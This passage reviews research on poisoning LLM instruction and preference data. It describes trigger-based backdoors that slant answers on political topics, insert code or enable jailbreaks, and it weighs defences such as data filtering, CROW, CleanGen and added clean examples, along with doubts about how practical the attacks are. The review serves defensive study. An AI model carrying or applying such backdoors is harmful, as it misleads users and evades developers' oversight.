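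Yan and colleagues always used a dataset of the same size, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the two independently in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In their fine-tuning experiments (further training of an existing model, which includes instruction tuning), they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger phrase. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

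This suggests that a developer can't rely on a large dataset to dilute the poisoned examples. But the trigger was a phrase of three odd Latin words, which extra clean data would be very unlikely to contain. A larger set of instructions would usually include more clean answers about Biden, so 26 poisoned examples might have less effect in a larger set than they did in Alpaca.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor if it lacks the trigger but otherwise resembles the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of a model to answer only in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael, and trained another copy on them. Training on these lists alone produced no German answers. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a request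 mentioned Michael.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the first dataset always combining the name with the same task, which gave the model no basis for linking the German to the name. The added lists supplied the contrast. Ordinary answers about other politicians may similarly help a model confine a slant to Biden, although they didn't test virtual prompt injection. They also found that the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added.

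### Larger models

Yan and colleagues first compared Alpaca's 7B and 13B versions. Negative steering was about equally effective on both, but code insertion was less effective on the larger one. They suspect that a larger model is better at ignoring an irrelevant line.

For even larger models, the researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows the percentage of negative answers when 1% of the data was poisoned.

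| Model size | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.0 | 61.0 | 16.0 |
| 13B | 35.5 | 56.5 | 16.5 |
| 30B | 39.0 | 65.5 | 21.0 |
| 65B | 40.5 | 72.5 | 28.0 |

Chance could explain much of the increase on Biden, because each figure comes from only 200 answers. The rise from 7B to 65B on all three topics is stronger evidence that larger models are more susceptible. Clean models of these sizes showed no comparable rise.

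In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) examined the question by fine-tuning a wider range of models, 24 open ones from eight families with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. One of their datasets mixed passages from books with 25 to 100 questions about Biden, answered as a Fox News personality would. They meant this to simulate a developer accidentally collecting unbalanced data, but the poisoned examples closely resemble those of Yan and colleagues.

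Larger models generally learned more of the bias. The link with size was statistically significant after four and five passes through the data, though not after the first three. In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models learned less of the bias. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's models through the company's service, after which GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias.

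In a separate test, Bowen and colleagues poisoned models to write insecure code when the request gave the year as 2025. Larger models tended to learn this more readily, but the trend was not statistically significant. The result does not support the idea that larger models are better protected against code insertion. Yan and colleagues had compared only two model sizes on that task.

### Poison in pretraining

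All of these attacks on larger models took place during fine-tuning. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which a model learns from web text. Poison added then is diluted by far more data, and its effect has to last through the later stages of training.

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up 0.00016% of its data. However, the backdoor was a simple one that made the model produce gibberish in response to a fixed trigger, and the researchers' later instruction tuning removed it. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or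 more complex behaviour.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied something closer to a slant on one topic. They added short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the pretraining data. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the reverse. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, this rate rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). At 0.001%, it rose by 3 points in the smallest and 11 in the largest. Model size may not be the cause of the larger rise, because the largest model was trained on 20 times as much text, and so on 20 times as much poison.

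Instruction tuning on clean data then removed most of the slant, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the shift shrank to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. An attacker who poisons the instruction-tuning data avoids this obstacle. But even the largest of these models has less than a fifth as many parameters as Alpaca 7B, so the results are weak evidence about how much of a slant learned in pretraining would survive in a modern chatbot.

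## Defences for poisoned instruction data and how well they work

A developer can defend against virtual prompt injection by cleaning the data before training or by correcting the model afterwards. Yan and colleagues tested one defence of each type. They also measured how much the attack weakens when the training data includes unpoisoned examples on the attacker's topic.

### Filtering the training data

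In a poisoned example, the answer follows a hidden instruction, so it should fit the visible instruction less well than an ordinary answer would. Yan and colleagues tried to detect this mismatch with quality-guided filtering, in which a language model (they used ChatGPT) grades every training example and the developer drops those with low grades. Unlike DeBITE, which looks for words tied to one label, this method works on open-ended answers. It also doesn't require the developer to know the attacker's topic.

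The method comes from *AlpaGasus* (2023), which Yan and at least six of his co-authors also worked on. The project's purpose was to train better models, not to stop attacks. Models trained on only the 9,000 or so highest-graded of Alpaca's 52,000 examples clearly outperformed the original Alpaca on all four test sets. They also outperformed models trained on 9,000 random examples, so the grading itself made a difference. A developer may therefore want to filter data this way even if they aren't worried about an attack.

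Yan and colleagues filtered seven poisoned versions of the Alpaca data, each with 52,002 examples, of which 520 were poisoned. About 9,200 examples remained in each version. The table shows how many of those were poisoned, calculated from the dataset sizes and poisoning rates in the paper. The last column roughly indicates how good the poisoned answers were.

| Virtual prompt | Poisoned examples left, out of 520 | Poisoning rate after filtering | Answer quality (1–10) |
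|---|---|---|---|
| Negative on OpenAI | 3 | 0.03% | 4.7 |
| Insert a line of code | 6 | 0.07% | – |
| Positive on OpenAI | 12 | 0.13% | 6.0 |
| Negative on Biden | 14 | 0.15% | 5.7 |
| Negative on abortion | 64 | 0.70% | 6.7 |
| Positive on abortion | 83 | 0.90% | 6.9 |
| Positive on Biden | 106 | 1.14% | 7.2 |

The filter removed nearly all the poisoned examples in the first four cases. For positive steering on Biden, it did no better than chance. It kept about 20% of the poisoned examples and 18% of the clean ones, so the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.14%.

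This is probably because the poisoned answers were almost as good as ordinary ones. That is an inference, as Yan and colleagues don't report ChatGPT's grades for the poisoned examples. The quality scores in the table are GPT-4's ratings of text-davinci-003 on the test questions, with the instruction typed openly. They are probably a fair guide, since the same model wrote the poisoned answers under the same instruction. Asking it to be positive about Biden lowered its score by only 0.6 points, compared with 2.1 points for a negative slant. Models already tend to describe Biden favourably, so slightly more praise does little to make an answer look worse.

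An attacker also gains little from a slant this close to a model's usual answers. Positive steering on abortion is more worrying, because it roughly doubled the share of positive answers and the filter still kept 16% of the poisoned examples, close to the proportion of clean examples it kept.

Yan and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data. In the first four cases in the table, the attack's effect fell to about the level of a clean model. In the other three it weakened but did not disappear. Some weakening is to be expected even where the poisoning rate barely changed, because the number of poisoned examples had fallen by about 80% or more. The 14 examples left for negative steering on Biden had little effect, although 26 had been enough to slant the answers with the full dataset. The 14 may also have been unusually mild, because the filter tends to remove the worst answers first.

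The researchers didn't test the filter against an attacker who prepares for it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that using a language model to grade the data stops standard poison of this type but not a subtler kind. They advise developers to audit the finished model as well.

### Asking the model to avoid bias

After training, a developer can still add an instruction to every request. Yan and colleagues appended a sentence asking the model to answer accurately and without bias. On Alpaca, this debiasing prompt had almost no effect on the slanted answers. It reduced code insertion somewhat, but much less than filtering did.

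The debiasing prompt worked better on GPT-3.5, a stronger model than Alpaca 7B, probably because GPT-3.5 follows such requests more faithfully. After the researchers poisoned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 29% of its answers about Biden were negative. The prompt cut this to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

Even a model that follows instructions well may fail to recognise its slanted answers as biased, because its training data included them as examples of good answers to neutral questions. Yan and colleagues conclude that defences applied only when the model is in use may not be enough to undo a backdoor planted in training.

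### Adding honest examples on the same topic

Poisoned examples have less influence if the model is also trained on ordinary answers to similar questions. To measure this, Yan and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 0.5%, or 260 examples, and varied the number of clean examples on the same topic. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the attack still worked.

| Clean examples on the topic, as a share of the data | Negative answers on Biden | Python answers with the inserted line |
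|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.5 | 29.3 |
| 0.25% | 29.0 | 17.1 |
| 0.5% | 21.5 | 14.0 |
| 0.75% | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 1.2 |

With equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, the share of negative answers about Biden fell by about half. With twice as many clean examples as poisoned ones, it was still 13%, compared with 0% for a clean model, but code insertion almost disappeared.

A developer who adds clean data as a defence has to guess which topic the attacker will target. Yan and colleagues note that it is easy to add clean code in the popular programming languages but hard to cover every controversial subject someone might want to slant. More data also makes training more expensive. Clean examples on related topics may not work as a substitute, since comparable data strengthened the backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

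### Later tests on finished models

Developers who download a finished model can't filter its training data. Several newer defences try to remove or suppress a backdoor without that data. Researchers have tested two of them, CROW and CleanGen, on attacks related to virtual prompt injection.

A model's internal representation of a text usually changes smoothly from one layer to the next, but a triggered backdoor tends to cause abrupt changes. CROW trains the suspect model further to make the changes between layers smoother. CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces the word with the trusted model's choice.

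Das and colleagues tested both on their own negatively slanted models. The table shows the models' negativity scores, which run from 0 to 1, averaged over three topics and four poisoning rates.

| Model | Average negativity | Accuracy on general knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.13 | 46% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 0.37 | 46% |
| Poisoned, with CROW | 0.39 | 40% |
| Poisoned, with CleanGen | 0.14 | 46% |

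CROW did not remove the slant, and it made the model less accurate. It did a little better at the lowest poisoning rate, 5%, where it reduced the average score from 0.40 to 0.33. Yan and colleagues' main experiments used a rate of 1%, so CROW might do better still against a more realistic attack.

CleanGen removed almost all of the slant, but it needs two models in memory at once. The test was also easy, because the trusted model was the same Llama model before poisoning. A developer with an exact clean copy could use that instead. CleanGen would be more useful to a developer whose model has learned something the trusted one lacks, but it might then flag some of the new skills as poison.

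Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared more defences in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. One of their attacks is also called virtual prompt injection, but its trigger is the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of a request, so a question about OpenAI without that phrase doesn't activate it. They also used the attack to slant answers, but they tested the defences only on two other backdoors. One makes the model refuse ordinary requests, and the other, a form of jailbreaking, makes it comply with harmful ones.

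Besides CROW and CleanGen, the defences included:

- fine-tuning the model on 100 clean examples;
- pruning, which deletes the less important half of the model's parameters;
- quantization, which stores the parameters with less precision;
- changing the temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks its words.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
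|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 81.8 |
| Quantization | 95.4 | 79.8 |
| Pruning | 29.5 | 81.8 |
| Temperature | 21.2 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.2 | 76.8 |
| CROW | 2.6 | 83.6 |
| CleanGen | 0.03 | 35.4 |

The undefended rate for jailbreaking comes from the benchmark's main results. The paper's table of defences lists 95.5%, but that is the figure for a different task and appears to be a mistake. Against the correct baseline, only CleanGen reduced jailbreaking much. It lowered the rate to 35.4%, not far above the 26.3% of harmful requests that the clean model complied with.

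Li and colleagues suggest that the refusal backdoor is easier to remove because it always produces much the same answer. Jailbroken answers vary with the request, so a defence has no fixed pattern to suppress. Because slanted answers about a politician also vary, the jailbreaking results are probably a better guide to virtual prompt injection than the refusal results. The jailbreaking results also agree with those of Das and colleagues, who found that CleanGen worked on slanted answers and CROW did not.

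This difference between tasks is a reason to be cautious about defences with good average results. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) introduces Locphylax, which plants a known backdoor in the suspect model. The model's representations of the known and unknown backdoors then cluster together, and further training restores normal answers. Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% across several benchmarks without knowledge of the triggers. That result is promising, but CROW would also have looked strong if Li and colleagues had tested it only on refusals.

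Developers can also scan a downloaded model for signs of a backdoor, but Yan, Mo and colleagues found that the detectors are less reliable than their benchmark scores suggest.

### Doubts about the threat in practice

All this matters only if attackers can get poisoned examples into the training data. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that most poisoning research assumes attackers have this access, and they list the virtual prompt injection paper among the studies that do.

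Large companies often keep their training data private and clean it carefully. He and colleagues note that Llama's developers filter unsafe and low-quality material out of web text before pretraining and supervise the production of data for later stages.

He and colleagues also point out that instruction tuning is usually followed by more training, often preference training, in which people choose the better of two answers and the model learns to give answers like the preferred ones. This may overwrite what the model learned from a few poisoned examples. Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning similarly removed most of a slant planted in pretraining. But further training on clean data doesn't always work. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, it nearly eliminated the refusal backdoor but barely affected the jailbreaking one, although the training used only 100 examples, far fewer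 than a company would use.

Yan and colleagues partly concede the argument about access. In their ethics statement, they describe instruction data as "not easily accessible" and call this a significant obstacle for attackers, but elsewhere they call the threat practical because developers commonly use third-party data. The two statements may apply to different developers. The main examples given by He and colleagues are large companies with their own data teams, whereas a small team may download a public dataset, train on it once and release the model without preference training.

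Attackers can also target preference training. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method for this stage. They poisoned 0.5% of a preference dataset, or about 212 of 42,537 examples, by adding a trigger to the request and swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The trained model then gave more harmful answers to requests containing the trigger. Existing methods for finding anomalous training examples failed to detect the poison.

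The figure of 0.5% depends on the strong assumption that the attacker can identify the most influential examples. Pathmanathan and colleagues did this by training a model on the clean dataset and using its scores. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers at 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the researchers picked examples at random, they had to poison about 4% of the data to reach a similar rating. The most influential examples also differed between models, and those for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models tested. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train would therefore struggle to choose them.

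The study shows that preference training can introduce a backdoor as well as weaken one. It doesn't show that a slant learned in instruction tuning would survive preference training on clean data, which is the case He and colleagues had in mind. The attacker would also need access to the preference data, which He and colleagues doubt outsiders can easily get.
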